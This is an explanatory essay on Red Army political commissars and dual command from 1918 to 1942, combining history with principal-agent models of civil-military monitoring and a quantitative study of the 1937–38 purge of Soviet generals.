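# Political commissars and dual command: close political supervision and its cost in battle

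## What were political commissars, and why did the Red Army have them?

Political commissars were representatives of the Communist Party and the Soviet government who served beside the military commanders of the Red Army, which the Bolsheviks founded in early 1918 after taking power in Russia. A commissar had authority equal to that of his unit's commander, and the commander's orders needed the commissar's assent. This arrangement is called dual command. Under one-man command (in Russian, *edinonachalie*), the commander alone makes decisions and bears responsibility for the unit. Between 1918 and 1942 the Soviet government introduced and withdrew dual command three times. The commissars have since become the standard example of a government weakening its army in battle to keep it loyal, but how much they actually weakened it is hard to determine.

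### An army without officers of its own

By early 1918 the old Imperial Army had largely fallen apart, and the Bolsheviks faced a civil war against the Whites, a loose collection of anti-Bolshevik armies with foreign backing. Leon Trotsky, the People's Commissar for Military Affairs, had the job of building a new army. A People's Commissar was a government minister, not one of the commissars who served in the regiments. Trotsky began with volunteers, who did badly against the Germans, and by the summer he was conscripting workers and peasants by age group.

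Conscription brought in soldiers but not people who knew how to run a staff or lead a division. Erich Wollenberg, a German communist who served in the Red Army, writes in his history *The Red Army* that the former sergeants and corporals of the Tsar's army were loyal and often had a good eye for tactics. But none had led anything larger than a company, and some kept a corporal's outlook even after promotion to command whole armies. Party members without military service learned remarkably fast, but there were far too few of them for an army that grew to five million. New military schools ran courses of about four months, and their graduates, barely trained as soldiers themselves, had to command half-companies and companies.

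That left the officers of the old army, whose use Trotsky defended in July 1918 before the Fifth Congress of Soviets, the country's supreme assembly. His speech survives with the congress's *Soviet Resolution on Military Matters* (1918). He argued that workers and peasants had never had the chance to become military experts, so the government had to take over the Tsar's officers just as it had taken over his machine-guns and armoured cars. He conceded that some might turn traitor, but said the government ran the same risk with the old regime's specialists it employed on the railways and in the banks. He saw no remedy except strict control. The delegates agreed and ordered that all these "military specialists" be registered and assigned to whatever posts the government chose. They promised respect to those who worked honestly and threatened with death any who used their posts for conspiracy.

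Over the whole war the Red Army took in roughly 75,000 of the old army's 250,000 officers. Some joined willingly, out of patriotism or revolutionary sympathy, but Wollenberg records that most were conscripted. He retells the story of a colonel whom the Bolsheviks arrested in Samara in the winter of 1918–19. Guards shot prisoners every day, so when they loaded the colonel and some twenty other former officers onto a lorry one morning, the men expected to be shot. The lorry instead took them to a building where a commissar was waiting to see them one at a time. By 1924 the colonel was commanding a Red Army division.

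The government had reason to doubt men it had recruited this way, because it could not tell beforehand which of them would stay loyal. General Yuri Danilov joined the Red side in early 1918, took part in the peace negotiations with Germany and went over to the Whites before the end of the year. General Nikolayev, by contrast, was captured by the Whites near Petrograd in 1919 and, according to Wollenberg, refused to join them and praised the Red Army with the rope already round his neck.

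In August, Trotsky (1918) wrote in *Order by the People's Commissar for Military Affairs* that only an insignificant minority of the old officers were working conscientiously. The government would force the rest to instruct troops but could not trust them with command, and he immediately promoted every former non-commissioned officer in the Red Army to platoon commander. But Connolly (1981), a US Army major, writes in *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* that most of the unit commanders whom commissars supervised in the Civil War were former tsarist officers. The Bolsheviks ended up giving command to the officers they had said they would keep away from it, and supervision by commissars made this tolerable.

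### What the commissar's signature meant

The basic rules for commissars date from an order published on 6 April 1918. That order, *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (Trotsky, 1918), defined the commissar as the direct political agent of Soviet power in the army and made his person inviolable.

Reports from the front went to both the commander and the commissar. The commander, as the military specialist, decided what to do and carried full responsibility for the result. The commissar then countersigned the order, vouching that it was given for military and not counter-revolutionary reasons. He was not vouching for the plan's merits. At the higher levels, where a Military Council of several members directed operations, an order was void unless at least one commissar had signed it. Once the commissar had signed, the order had the force of law and he had to make sure the troops carried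 it out. If he overlooked disobedience, he faced dismissal and prosecution.

A commissar who thought a plan stupid could not stop it, only report his dissatisfaction to the next Military Council up the chain. He could countermand an operational order only if he had grounds to believe that the commander had a counter-revolutionary motive.

This power is narrower than the phrase "dual command" suggests. Formally, the commissar checked motives and left competence to the commander, but he usually had to infer the motive from the order itself. An order to withdraw may look the same whether it saves a regiment or hands a town to the enemy, and telling the difference takes military judgement, which many commissars lacked. The government picked them for revolutionary firmness, and the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Political commissar* (1993) describes them as usually lacking military competence. It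 also says they had a general veto, without the April restriction, and that professional officers resented the interference. Both accounts of the commissar's power are probably right, since the restriction was the formal rule but a nervous commissar could stretch his power into a general veto.

In an article of that autumn, *The Communist Party and the Red Army*, Trotsky (1918) divided the work between commander and commissar by sphere, but the spheres overlapped. The commissar had the fewest rights in operations, since "there cannot be two commanders at once", least of all in battle. Yet no order forbade him to give advice on operations or to supervise how the troops carried them out, and Trotsky expected a capable commissar to have real influence there. In organisation, administration and supply, the two men had practically identical rights. They referred minor disagreements upwards, but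 if they disagreed day after day on essentials, their superiors had to remove one of them. Political education belonged to the commissar, though Trotsky thought a good commander would take an interest in it too.

Trotsky also complained of the "grumbler-commissar", who arrived at a regiment determined to impose stricter control before he knew anything about it, met resistance, and blamed everything from the commander to the regulations. Trotsky thought such men needed to learn to use the power they had without disrupting other people's work, rather than be given more.

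At the Party's Eighth Congress in March 1919, a "military opposition" pressed for stronger commissars with more influence over operations as well as administration. It included many old Bolsheviks who disliked taking orders from the Tsar's former officers. Trotsky's policy won with Lenin's support, by 174 votes to 85 with 32 abstentions, according to the biography *Trotsky: The Sword of the Revolution*. The delegates left command decisions to the commanders, but called for new rules that would let commissars impose disciplinary penalties, arrest people and send them for trial. They also made commissars responsible for periodic written assessments of the commanders. Under the April order a commissar had no authority to judge his commander's tactics, but the commander would know that the commissar was assessing him.

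### Commissars, Party cells and Special Sections

Accounts of the Red Army often run together three sorts of overseer that had different powers and answered to different people.

Each commissar was an official with a say over one commander's orders. At first an All-Russian Bureau of Military Commissars coordinated the commissars and wrote their instructions. The 1919 congress replaced the Bureau with a Political Department, headed by a member of the Party's Central Committee, under the Revolutionary War Council, which directed the whole army. Lower political departments, in the armies and divisions, did the day-to-day Party work near the front. The congress also expected the political departments to weed out unreliable or careerist commissars. From the end of 1919 the system extended below the battalion, where the political officer was called a *politruk*, or political instructor.

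Party organisations were distinct from the commissars. They were cells of ordinary Communist soldiers within a unit, and they could neither sign orders nor block them. A cell gave the commissar support in the ranks, and in the theses that the 1919 congress adopted, Trotsky argued that commissars could do their work fully only where one existed. Membership was supposed to bring duties without privileges. In an order of December 1918, he told Communist soldiers that they had the same rights as any other soldier "and not a hair's breadth more", and that those who looted or showed cowardice would be held doubly responsible. That he needed to issue the order suggests that some members thought membership did bring privileges.

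The Special Sections were the secret police inside the army, doing among soldiers what the Cheka, the first Soviet secret police, did among civilians. The 1919 congress wanted to put each army's or front's Special Section under the commissar of that army or front, and to leave a central Special Section with general guidance only. Had this lasted, the commissar would have controlled the police as well as the Party work. By the late 1930s, however, the Special Sections belonged to the NKVD, the Cheka's successor, and had their own chain of command. This separation matters in judging dual command, because a government could end the commissar's power to countersign orders and still keep the Special Sections in place.

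### What supervision bought in the Civil War

According to *Trotsky with troops*, an eyewitness account, commissars first gained real standing in the units several months after the April order. This happened in the weeks before the Red Army retook Kazan, on the Volga, on 10 September 1918. Worker-Communists from Petrograd, Moscow and other industrial towns joined the newly formed units, commissars acted as revolutionary leaders, and revolutionary tribunals passed a few exemplary sentences. The account describes a disintegrating mass becoming an army within weeks.

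Trotsky (1919), in *Order No.82*, went further and declared that without the commissars there would have been no army capable of fighting. He was praising his own creation. Somewhat better evidence is that the Bolshevik leaders kept the old officers despite great pressure to dismiss them. In early 1919, with a White army approaching the Volga, Lenin passed Trotsky a note asking whether they should dismiss all the specialists and make an old Bolshevik commander-in-chief. Trotsky later recalled answering that at least thirty thousand of them were serving and that there were a hundred dependable ones for every traitor. Lenin dropped the idea and defended keeping them at the Party congress.

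The front around Tsaritsyn, later Stalingrad, offers a rough comparison. Kliment Voroshilov and other Party loyalists who despised the Tsar's officers ran the army there. Their politics were beyond suspicion, but they were very hard to command. In October 1918 Trotsky complained to Lenin that they were not even sending in reports of their operations, and he said Voroshilov had told him openly that they carried out only the orders they thought right. Trotsky was a hostile witness, since Stalin was backing Voroshilov against him. Still, the episode helps explain why the Red Army accepted professional officers supervised by commissars. Loyal amateurs did not necessarily obey orders, and the professionals at least knew how to fight a campaign.

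The commissars' main achievement in the Civil War was to let the government use skilled people it did not trust. It is impossible to say how much they contributed to the victory, because the tribunals, the death penalty for treason and the officers' own patriotism also encouraged the officers to serve loyally, and nobody tried using the old officers without supervision. Wollenberg adds that the Tsar's army had been backward by European standards, and that the Reds needed only to reach that standard as long as they were fighting Russian Whites under Russian officers. Dual command was good enough against an enemy of similar quality, but we can infer little from this about how much it would weaken the army against a better one.

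### Three periods of dual command

Trotsky did not mean the arrangement to last. In Order No. 82, of March 1919, he explained that the government had split command in two because it had hardly any commanders who understood the new army's purpose. He expected the reason to fade as the schools turned out Red officers, as the old ones became attached to the new army, and as commissars gained enough experience to take over units themselves. One person would then do both jobs. (Mikhail Frunze, a Party man who rose to high command in the war and succeeded Trotsky as head of the army, had made more or less this journey.)

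The first withdrawal of dual command followed that reasoning. Under Frunze's reform, the commander's operational orders no longer needed a second signature, and a political assistant countersigned only orders that strictly concerned Party matters. The government extended the reform unit by unit, depending on how reliable it judged each commander. It could do this because many commanders were already Party members. By 1925, on Connolly's figures, these included well over 75 per cent of corps commanders and almost half of company, regimental and divisional commanders.

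Sources disagree on when commissars lost their equality with commanders. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine gives 1924, while Connolly dates the reform to 1925 and its completion in all units to 1931. Either starting date is defensible because the change was gradual, but 1925 fits better with Frunze's reform.

| Years | Who commanded | Position of the political officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 to 1924 or 1925 | Dual command | Commissar, equal to the commander; countersigns his orders |
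| 1925 to 1937 | One-man command, in all units by 1931 | Political assistant; countersigns Party matters only |
| May 1937 to August 1940 | Dual command | Commissar, again equal to the commander |
| August 1940 to July 1941 | One-man command | Deputy commander for political affairs (*zampolit*), subordinate to the commander |
| July 1941 to October 1942 | Dual command | Commissar, again equal to the commander |
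| From October 1942 | One-man command | Deputy commander for political affairs, subordinate to the commander |

The table makes the 1920s in particular look more orderly than they were. *Of Horses and Men*, the opening chapter of the history *The Red Army and the Second World War*, describes the commanders of 1927 as often lacking authority over their men and "at the mercy of political commissars", two years after the reform had supposedly begun to free them. It also cites a report on the 1926 manoeuvres in which Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a former tsarist lieutenant who then headed the Red Army's headquarters, found commanders slow to decide and initiative "an extremely rare phenomenon". Political interference may have contributed to this. But most of these commanders were poorly educated peasants, many of their men trained for only about a month a year, and headquarters lost contact with its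 units when the telephone lines failed. Timid command in the Red Army had several causes, and it existed well before the disasters that people usually blame on commissars.

By 1930 former tsarist officers made up only about a tenth of the officer corps, so the problem that commissars had solved in 1918 had mostly gone by the time Stalin brought them back in 1937. Bruz (2025) found in *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians* that Western historians connect Stalin's decision with the coming repression of the army.

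## Why might a government watch its army closely, and how can that weaken it?

Every government with an army faces a problem that was acute for the Bolsheviks in 1918. The political scientist Peter Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, writes that a government needs an army strong enough to do whatever the government asks and obedient enough to do only that. An army that can beat any foreign enemy can also overthrow the government, but a government that weakens its army to prevent this may lose the next war. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, traces the worry back to Plato, who wanted a city's guardians to be like good guard dogs, dangerous to enemies and gentle to friends.

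### Working, shirking and punishment

In *Armed Servants*, first published in 2003, Feaver (2009) borrowed a framework from economics to explain how governments handle the problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee. The agent usually knows more about the work, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. *Agency Theory*, an article that assesses Feaver's ideas for use in Africa, compares the government to a car owner who cannot tell what is wrong with his car. He must ask a mechanic, who earns more from a bigger repair. Generals who dislike a mission have a similar reason to exaggerate how many troops it needs.

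Feaver calls it "working" when the army diligently does what the government wants, and "shirking" when it does anything else. Swain (2014), in *About Face*, reports that Feaver's definition of shirking includes incompetence, insolence, and carrying out orders in a way that undermines the government's ability to make later decisions. By this standard, Voroshilov's army at Tsaritsyn was shirking, however hard it fought for the Bolsheviks, because its leaders carried out only the orders they agreed with.

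The theory describes a three-step game. First, the government chooses how closely to monitor the army. The army then works or shirks, depending on how far its wishes differ from the government's and on whether it expects the government to catch and punish it. If the government catches the army shirking, it decides whether to punish it.

A government can monitor its army lightly or intrusively. The lightest methods are to pick officers carefully or to promise to leave them alone if they behave. Feaver assumes that officers value autonomy, so this promise works as a reward. Another light method is to rely on "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists or a rival service who will complain if something goes wrong. "Police patrols", in which the government sends its own people to audit and inspect, are more intrusive. The most intrusive method is to take back decisions that the government had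 left to the army.

The early Red Army had something close to each of these. Party cells could raise the alarm from the ranks, and the Special Sections patrolled. Requiring the commissar's signature was one of the more intrusive methods, because it took back part of the commander's authority to issue orders.

Economists who study principals and agents mostly assume that an agent caught misbehaving is punished automatically. Feaver drops this assumption because the people a government wants to punish have weapons, and attempts to discipline armies have set off coups. Even in a safe democracy, a president who punishes a popular general loses support. Feaver lists punishments that include closer monitoring, budget cuts, forced retirement, courts martial and "extralegal" action, which covers both private rebukes and Stalin's purges.

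Owens summarises how Feaver used this idea to explain American history. During the Cold War the generals and the politicians often wanted different things, but the generals mostly worked as directed, because monitoring was fairly easy and they expected to be punished if they shirked. President Truman, though unpopular, had dismissed General MacArthur, a national hero, which showed other officers that they could be punished too. In the 1990s civilians still monitored intrusively, yet the army shirked more, partly because officers doubted that President Clinton could punish them. This explanation depends on measuring how intrusive the monitoring was, which is hard. Owens himself says there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years.

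Feaver thought his theory applied only where the army accepts the government's right to punish it. *Agency Theory* disputes this, because the game the theory describes exists wherever a government and an army both want the upper hand, and a coup is the most extreme form of shirking. The Red Army of 1918 fits the wider view better. Many of its officers had never accepted the Bolsheviks' right to rule, but they could still weigh the chance that a commissar would catch them and a tribunal would have them shot.

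### A worked example

Feaver also develops the theory as a formal game. A much simplified version, with purely illustrative numbers, is enough to show the logic. Let S be what the army gains by shirking, P what punishment costs it, d the chance that the government detects shirking, and q the chance that it punishes what it detects. The army works if

d × q × P > S

Suppose S is 4, P is 10, and the government always punishes shirking it detects (q = 1). If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the army gains 4 by shirking and expects to lose 3, so it shirks. At 60 per cent it expects to lose 6, so it works. The break-even point is 40 per cent.

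Suppose close monitoring raises detection from 30 to 60 per cent, and the government loses 5 from shirking. If it loses 2 from monitoring, it comes out 3 ahead by watching closely. If it loses 6 from monitoring, it ends up 1 worse off and does better to tolerate the shirking.

If the government punishes only half of the shirking it detects, the expected penalty under close monitoring drops from 6 to 3, and the army shirks even though the government is watching. The government then spends 2 on monitoring and still loses 5 from the shirking. This is roughly how Feaver describes the 1990s. In this simple game the monitoring is wasted, though in practice the government might still gain by discovering the shirking early enough to limit the damage.

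Monitoring an army requires paying overseers, and it also reduces the army's ability to fight. In 1918 this would have seemed worthwhile to the Red Army, because a disloyal officer could hand a town to the Whites. As officers become more loyal, the expected loss from disloyalty shrinks, and as the enemy gets better, clumsy supervision does more harm. A government may also misjudge this tradeoff, because it can see a general defect but has no record of the attack that a nervous commander never proposed. For this reason, I expect governments to oversupervise, at least until they lose a battle.

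Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, compared limited American uses of force from different technological eras. They argue that as technology lets presidents monitor operations more closely, and officers feel they are losing autonomy, the two sides bargain more, mostly tacitly, over how much the president will commit to a crisis. An officer who can no longer quietly depart from his orders has more reason to bargain over the mission in advance. Easier monitoring would then reduce hidden shirking without removing the disagreement that caused it.

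A government can also watch its army closely without being able to judge its work. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, uses the economist Gordon Tullock's work on bureaucracy to explain why such judgement is so difficult in defence. An overseer can see at a glance whether somebody has changed a tyre, but not how much thought went into a war plan. President Roosevelt learned that his own chiefs' planning was thin only when he could compare it with British plans, which were backed by many more staff studies. Wood finds that adding overseers above the American services since the 1940s has had a mixed record at best.

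Tullock's arithmetic offers one reason a government might want an overseer at every level. If each of ten levels obeys 90 per cent of its orders, only about 35 per cent of what the leader wants is carried out at the bottom. If supervision raised obedience at each level to 95 per cent, the figure would be about 60 per cent. The gain depends on the overseers not making the orders themselves worse.

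Lack of information only partly explains why civilians defer to the military. *Principals with Agency* (2022) presents this deference as a choice, since civilians often defer even when they have their own knowledge and analysis. A government able to judge its generals may still prefer not to, and a commissar who understood tactics might still have signed whatever orders his commander put in front of him.

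### Huntington's two kinds of control

Feaver was arguing against Samuel Huntington, whose book *The Soldier and the State* (1957) had dominated the subject for decades. Huntington thought a government could have an army that was both obedient and strong through what he called objective control, in which civilians decide policy and leave military matters to a professional officer corps. In return, the officers stay out of politics and serve any government that holds legitimate authority. Under subjective control, civilians secure obedience by intruding in military matters, which, in Owens's summary of Huntington, leads to failure on the battlefield.

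Dual command is close to a pure case of subjective control, but the Red Army's defeats do not prove Huntington right. The Bolsheviks could hardly have used objective control in 1918, because it depends on officers who regard the government as legitimate, and many of the Tsar's officers did not. *Agency Theory* also points out that Huntington's argument risks being circular, because he defines a professional officer partly by willingness to obey civilians and then explains obedience by professionalism.

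Civilian intrusion does not always ruin an army. The historian Eliot Cohen found that Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt interfered constantly with their generals and won their wars. Peter Feaver found that civilians habitually intruded into military affairs throughout the Cold War, which the United States also won. But these examples are limited evidence about commissars, because a president questioning a few generals about strategy is very different from an official in every regiment whose signature the commander needs during a battle.

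### Loyalty or competence

A government can avoid some of the monitoring by appointing people it already trusts, but they may be less competent. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, examines this trade-off between loyalty and competence. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits the paper as the first to model it in autocracies.

In their model, a dictator needs a deputy, and an enemy may try to recruit that deputy for a plot. A competent deputy is better at judging whether the plot will succeed. That judgment makes him useful in ordinary business but dangerous when the dictator is weak. A mediocre deputy cannot tell whether a plot will succeed, so he is more likely to stay loyal. Dictators who feel vulnerable therefore choose mediocre deputies. In the Moscow Times column *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two authors called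 this a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is no good for precise forecasts.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives a similar trade-off differently. In his model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and their loyalty affects the dictator's chances of survival. Incompetent subordinates have more reason to protect the dictator because they are likely to fall with him, while capable ones can hope for a job under the next ruler. Tullock had made a related distinction, which Wood uses, between "courtiers", who owe everything to the ruler, and "barons", whose wealth, charisma or expertise lets them act independently.

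The old Imperial officers' power came from their expertise. The Bolsheviks could have replaced them with men chosen for loyalty, and around Tsaritsyn they more or less did. Commissars made it possible to keep the expert officers instead, so close monitoring in 1918 probably raised the army's competence. It would lower competence only if the commissars began to decide who got promoted and favoured the politically safe.

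### What coercion does to a soldier's effort

*Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2022) models how fear affects the amount of effort and risk ordinary soldiers choose to take on. The model concerns repression that soldiers were exposed to before joining the army, so applying it to commissars requires a further inference.

Each soldier has some motivation of his own, ω. He has also seen a level of repression r, which alienates him from the state at a rate α. If nobody punished him, he would choose an effort of ω − αr. His commanders order an effort of ā. If he falls short, he expects a punishment that grows with the shortfall and with the repression he has seen, at a rate δ, because people who have watched the state punish take its threats more seriously. He chooses his effort a to make his total loss as small as possible:

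loss = (a − (ω − αr))² + δr(ā − a)²

The left-hand term is his discomfort at acting against his own inclination. The right-hand term is the punishment, and it applies only if a is below ā. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to a and set the result to zero:

2(a − (ω − αr)) − 2δr(ā − a) = 0

Collecting the terms in a gives the best effort, a*:

a* = (ω − αr + δrā) / (1 + δr)

This is a weighted average of the effort he would choose freely, with weight 1, and the effort his commanders order, with weight δr. The more he fears punishment, the closer his effort is to what they order. The formula holds when ω is at most ā + αr. A keener soldier, with ω above that limit, exceeds his orders anyway, so the threat of punishment does not affect him and he gives ω − αr.

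Suppose the ordered effort is 10 and r, α and δ all equal 1. A reluctant soldier with a motivation of 4 would give 4 without repression and (4 − 1 + 10) / 2 = 6.5 with it. For a keen soldier with a motivation of 14, repression reduces effort from 14 to 13.

| Soldier's motivation | Effort without repression | Effort with repression |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 14 | 13 |

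The threat outweighs the resentment only when ω is below ā − α/δ, which is 9 here. Even the soldier who would have done exactly what his commanders ordered now does slightly less.

Whether repression raises the army's average effort depends on how much effort the commanders order. If half the soldiers start at an effort of 4 and half at 14, repression raises the average from 9 to 9.75. But if the commanders order an effort of only 5, the reluctant soldiers stay at 4, the keen ones still drop to 13, and the average falls to 8.5. Rozenas and colleagues prove more generally that if the ordered effort is high enough, repression raises average effort and fewer soldiers shirk, but fewer also exceed their orders.

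They therefore expected soldiers from heavily repressed places to die in action more often, desert or surrender less often, and win fewer medals for bravery, and they found this pattern in Soviet records. Repression should have led to more shirking if it had only alienated soldiers, and to more medals if it had made them eager to prove their loyalty.

In the model, the keen soldier reduces his effort only because he resents the state. If α is zero, his effort returns to 14, because no one is punished for doing more than he was told. A commander under suspicion might well be punished for it, because departing from a plan can look like sabotage even when it is sensible. If the punishment applied to doing more than ordered as well as less, the keen soldier's effort would fall to (14 − 1 + 10) / 2, or 11.5. Fear alone would then reduce initiative, even among officers who believed in the regime.

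### Five costs, and how to detect them

Close monitoring could weaken an army by causing delay, dividing responsibility, letting unqualified people interfere, creating fear, or selecting people for loyalty over skill. These problems are easy to confuse because all of them lead to badly fought battles, but they should leave different traces in the records.

Close supervision weakens an army most directly by delaying orders. If an order needs two signatures, the situation may change before the commissar signs. War diaries that note the time would show how long commanders took to issue orders after a report came in, both when they needed a commissar's assent and when they didn't. The difference should be largest in fast-moving fighting. In an offensive that the staff prepared for weeks, the second signature would do almost no harm.

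When two people share command, each can leave a hard decision to the other and blame him afterwards. Signs of this would be contradictory orders, quarrels sent up to superiors in the middle of an operation, and inquiries in which commander and commissar accuse each other. The best test would follow the same pairs of men through a change in the rules on who commands. If divided responsibility was the problem, they should perform better once one of them clearly answered for the unit, even though neither had learned anything new.

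To show that an unqualified commissar interfered, researchers need evidence of what the commander wanted to do before the commissar objected. Drafts of orders and complaints to higher headquarters might supply it, as might memoirs, though these need more caution. Researchers could also compare commissars who had military training with those who had none, since the trained ones should have done less damage. Researchers would still miss some interference, because a commander who knows what his commissar will refuse may never write the order down.

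Frightened commanders avoid using their own judgment. They ask permission for small things, hide bad news, and repeat a failed attack because they were ordered to attack. A commander could fear the secret police whether or not a commissar had to sign his orders, so it is useful to compare timidity with the pattern of arrests. If commanders became more timid wherever officers were arrested, and stayed timid after commissars lost their power, then removing the requirement for a commissar's signature would not have solved the problem.

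When a government promotes officers for loyalty, the damage should appear only after several rounds of promotions. It should also outlast any reform, because a government can stop requiring a commissar's signature in a day but needs years to train a divisional commander. Personnel files would show whether officers with good political assessments rose faster than those with better training or results in the field.

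All these tests have to allow for poor training, which can produce the same symptoms. Tukhachevsky's 1926 report described hesitant commanders, and their behaviour would look much the same in a war diary whether they feared their overseers or had never learned to manoeuvre a regiment.

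## What did the purges of 1937–38 do to the officers and to their overseers?

In May 1937 the Soviet government put commissars back beside its commanders, and the NKVD began arresting generals in large numbers. The decree on commissars, listed in the Presidential Library's *Collection of laws and regulations of the Workers' and Peasants' Government* (1937), also set up military councils in the military districts, the army's large regional commands.

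Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, counted 11 arrests of generals in all of 1936, 15 in April 1937 and 66 in May. Arrests peaked between June 1937 and January 1938. The best-known victim was Tukhachevsky, by then a marshal and deputy head of the defence ministry. Under torture he confessed to being a German agent. A closed court sentenced him and seven other senior commanders to death on 11 June, and all eight were executed by the next day.

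A statute of 15 August 1937 set out the commissars' powers and made commanders share command with them again. A 1939 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past quotes the Red Army's own newspaper as calling the commissar "the chief power in the Red Army". The decree that abolished the statute in 1940 provided for "full unity of command" and made the commander the "absolute director of troops", responsible for political work as well (*Commissars Converted into Political Deputies*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, 1940).

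In 1918 commissars watched officers the Bolsheviks had inherited from the Tsar. Of the 1,844 generals alive when the purge began, only 108 had been lieutenant colonels or higher in the old army, so the new commissars mostly watched men who had risen to high rank under the Soviet government.

### Which generals the NKVD arrested

Zakharov and Sonin collected biographies of the Red Army's high command. In 1935 and 1936 the government gave 1,864 people ranks equivalent to general or admiral. Fewer than half were regular commanders, over a quarter were political officers, and the rest included engineers, doctors and military judges.

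By the end of 1939 the government had executed at least 780 of them, or 41.8 per cent. Another 28 died awaiting trial, two killed themselves during arrest, and up to 161 went to prison camps, where at least 68 died. The NKVD arrested at least 117 more and released them without conviction, and at least 95 of these returned to service. The fate of 127 is unknown. These figures come from the study's main text, while its abstract gives a total of 1,863 and rounds the share executed up to "almost a half".

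The victims in the table are people the government executed or imprisoned and people who died in custody. The table leaves out 20 people who died of unrelated causes before the purge.

| Rank, or its equivalent | Number | Victims | Victims as a share of those whose fate is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Army commander | 35 | 31 | 91% |
| Corps commander | 113 | 97 | 87% |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 62% |
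| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 50% |
| All | 1,844 | 971 | 57% |

Zakharov and Sonin then examined which characteristics raised the risk among generals of similar rank, branch, age and background. An official visit to Germany, which many officers made while the two armies cooperated in the 1920s, added about 13 percentage points. Ethnic Latvians had a predicted risk of 90 per cent, against 53 per cent for Russians. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, whose old comrades included Voroshilov and other friends of Stalin, had a risk about 12 points lower than other generals.

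### Was Stalin answering a real plot?

To test whether Stalin was reacting to a conspiracy, Zakharov and Sonin start from a model in which generals form a network and any of them might draw his contacts into a coup. The dictator can arrest only some of them. If he knows that a particular general is plotting, he should arrest the people around that general. If he knows nothing, they argue, he should spread the arrests evenly, so that a plotter has too few allies within reach. In their example, he can arrest four of twelve generals, and without information he arrests every third one.

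Spreading arrests evenly is not always best, however. Suppose the twelve generals form a ring, each linked to the two nearest on each side. Arresting every third general leaves the other eight connected, but arresting two neighbouring pairs on opposite sides of the ring splits the survivors into two separate groups of four. A dictator with no information might therefore make clustered arrests, so clusters would not have proved that Stalin knew of a plot. The absence of clusters is better evidence that he knew of none, since a dictator who knew of a plot would have little reason to leave the plotters' associates alone.

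The arrests were widely scattered. Zakharov and Sonin matched 6,749 pairs of officers and immediate superiors from service records, and the correlation between the two men's fates never exceeded 0.06, where 1 would mean that they always shared the same fate. Officers who had served under Tukhachevsky or his co-defendants faced a slightly higher risk in the spring of 1937 and no clear extra risk after that. The arrest of a past or present commander raised an officer's own risk of arrest on any given day by about 28 per cent, whereas being Latvian roughly doubled it.

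Stalin was therefore probably not rounding up conspirators he could identify. But the test cannot show whether he believed in a conspiracy, because a ruler who thought his army was full of hidden traitors would also scatter his arrests.

Whitewood (2015), in *Subversion in the Red Army and the Military Purge of 1937-38*, argues that Stalin believed the charges against the officers. Earlier historians, including John Erickson and Robert Conquest, thought he wanted to remove the last force that could rival him. Whitewood thinks the timing makes this hard to accept, because Stalin was spending heavily on defence and expected a major war. He argues that Stalin had long resisted a serious crackdown on the army and acted in 1937 because a spy scare convinced him that waiting was more dangerous. Whitewood (2012), in *The Red Army and the Terror*, calls the purge a last-minute action "made from a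 position of weakness".

The secret police had helped to create this fear. In the 1920s they spread false rumours that Tukhachevsky and other prominent officers belonged to a White conspiracy, hoping to trap real Whites. The operation caught some important Whites, but the rumours circulated among émigrés and in intelligence reports. Whitewood thinks they later helped to undermine trust in the high command.

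The government's two sets of overseers also had opposite incentives when they reported on the army, and Stalin had no dependable way to tell which was right. The Political Administration, successor to the Political Department of 1919, was responsible for the army's political reliability, so it had reason to call the army reliable. In 1927 it described the influence of Trotsky's supporters as insignificant. That same year the head of the secret police, whose job was to find enemies, wrote that the army had "already been partly contaminated".

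### Did the purge remove the best officers?

Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin targeted the most competent officers, and their main evidence is age. They reason that if the army promotes people for both merit and length of service, the younger of two men at the same rank probably got there on merit. Among generals of the same rank who were alike in other recorded respects, one who was ten years younger was about 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to be a victim. The predicted risk was 66 per cent for a 40-year-old and 38 per cent for a 60-year-old, although the average age was 43 and few generals were close to 60.

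This would be convincing in an army with regular promotions, but the Red Army had not been one. The historian Roger Reese (2014), on HistoryNet, writes that most of its senior officers had risen to high command young, during the Civil War. They owed their positions to their record in a low-technology war and to Party loyalty. A young corps commander might have been talented or politically well placed in 1919. Zakharov and Sonin also suggest that a dictator might fear younger men because they are more inclined to take political risks, so Stalin could have targeted youth without caring about skill.

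The more direct measures of competence give weaker results. Higher military education by 1923 added 8 or 9 points to the risk, and a rank of major or above in the Tsar's army added 12 to 14, but neither result is statistically firm. Generals who had won the Order of the Red Banner, the main Soviet decoration of the Civil War, were no more likely to be victims than other generals.

For a second test, Zakharov and Sonin looked at 1,107 officers who were generals when Germany invaded in June 1941. About a third were promoted during the war, and a general ten years younger was about 18 percentage points more likely to be promoted. Youth had put officers in danger in 1937, but it apparently helped them in wartime. The data run to May 1945, although the paper's introduction describes these as promotions in the first year of the war. They therefore cover the victories as well as the defeats, and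 cannot by themselves show that the purge caused the disasters of 1941. Younger men might also have been promoted because they had more stamina, or because they got the commands where promotions were available.

One further result supports Zakharov and Sonin. Generals who held high rank in 1935 and survived the purge were about 10 points more likely to be promoted than otherwise similar colleagues, which suggests that the purged generation had experience the army later found useful. Zakharov and Sonin call their evidence "admittedly correlational", but the Harris School of Public Policy (2025), where Sonin teaches, presented the study as evidence that the purge "directly impacted" the failures of 1941.

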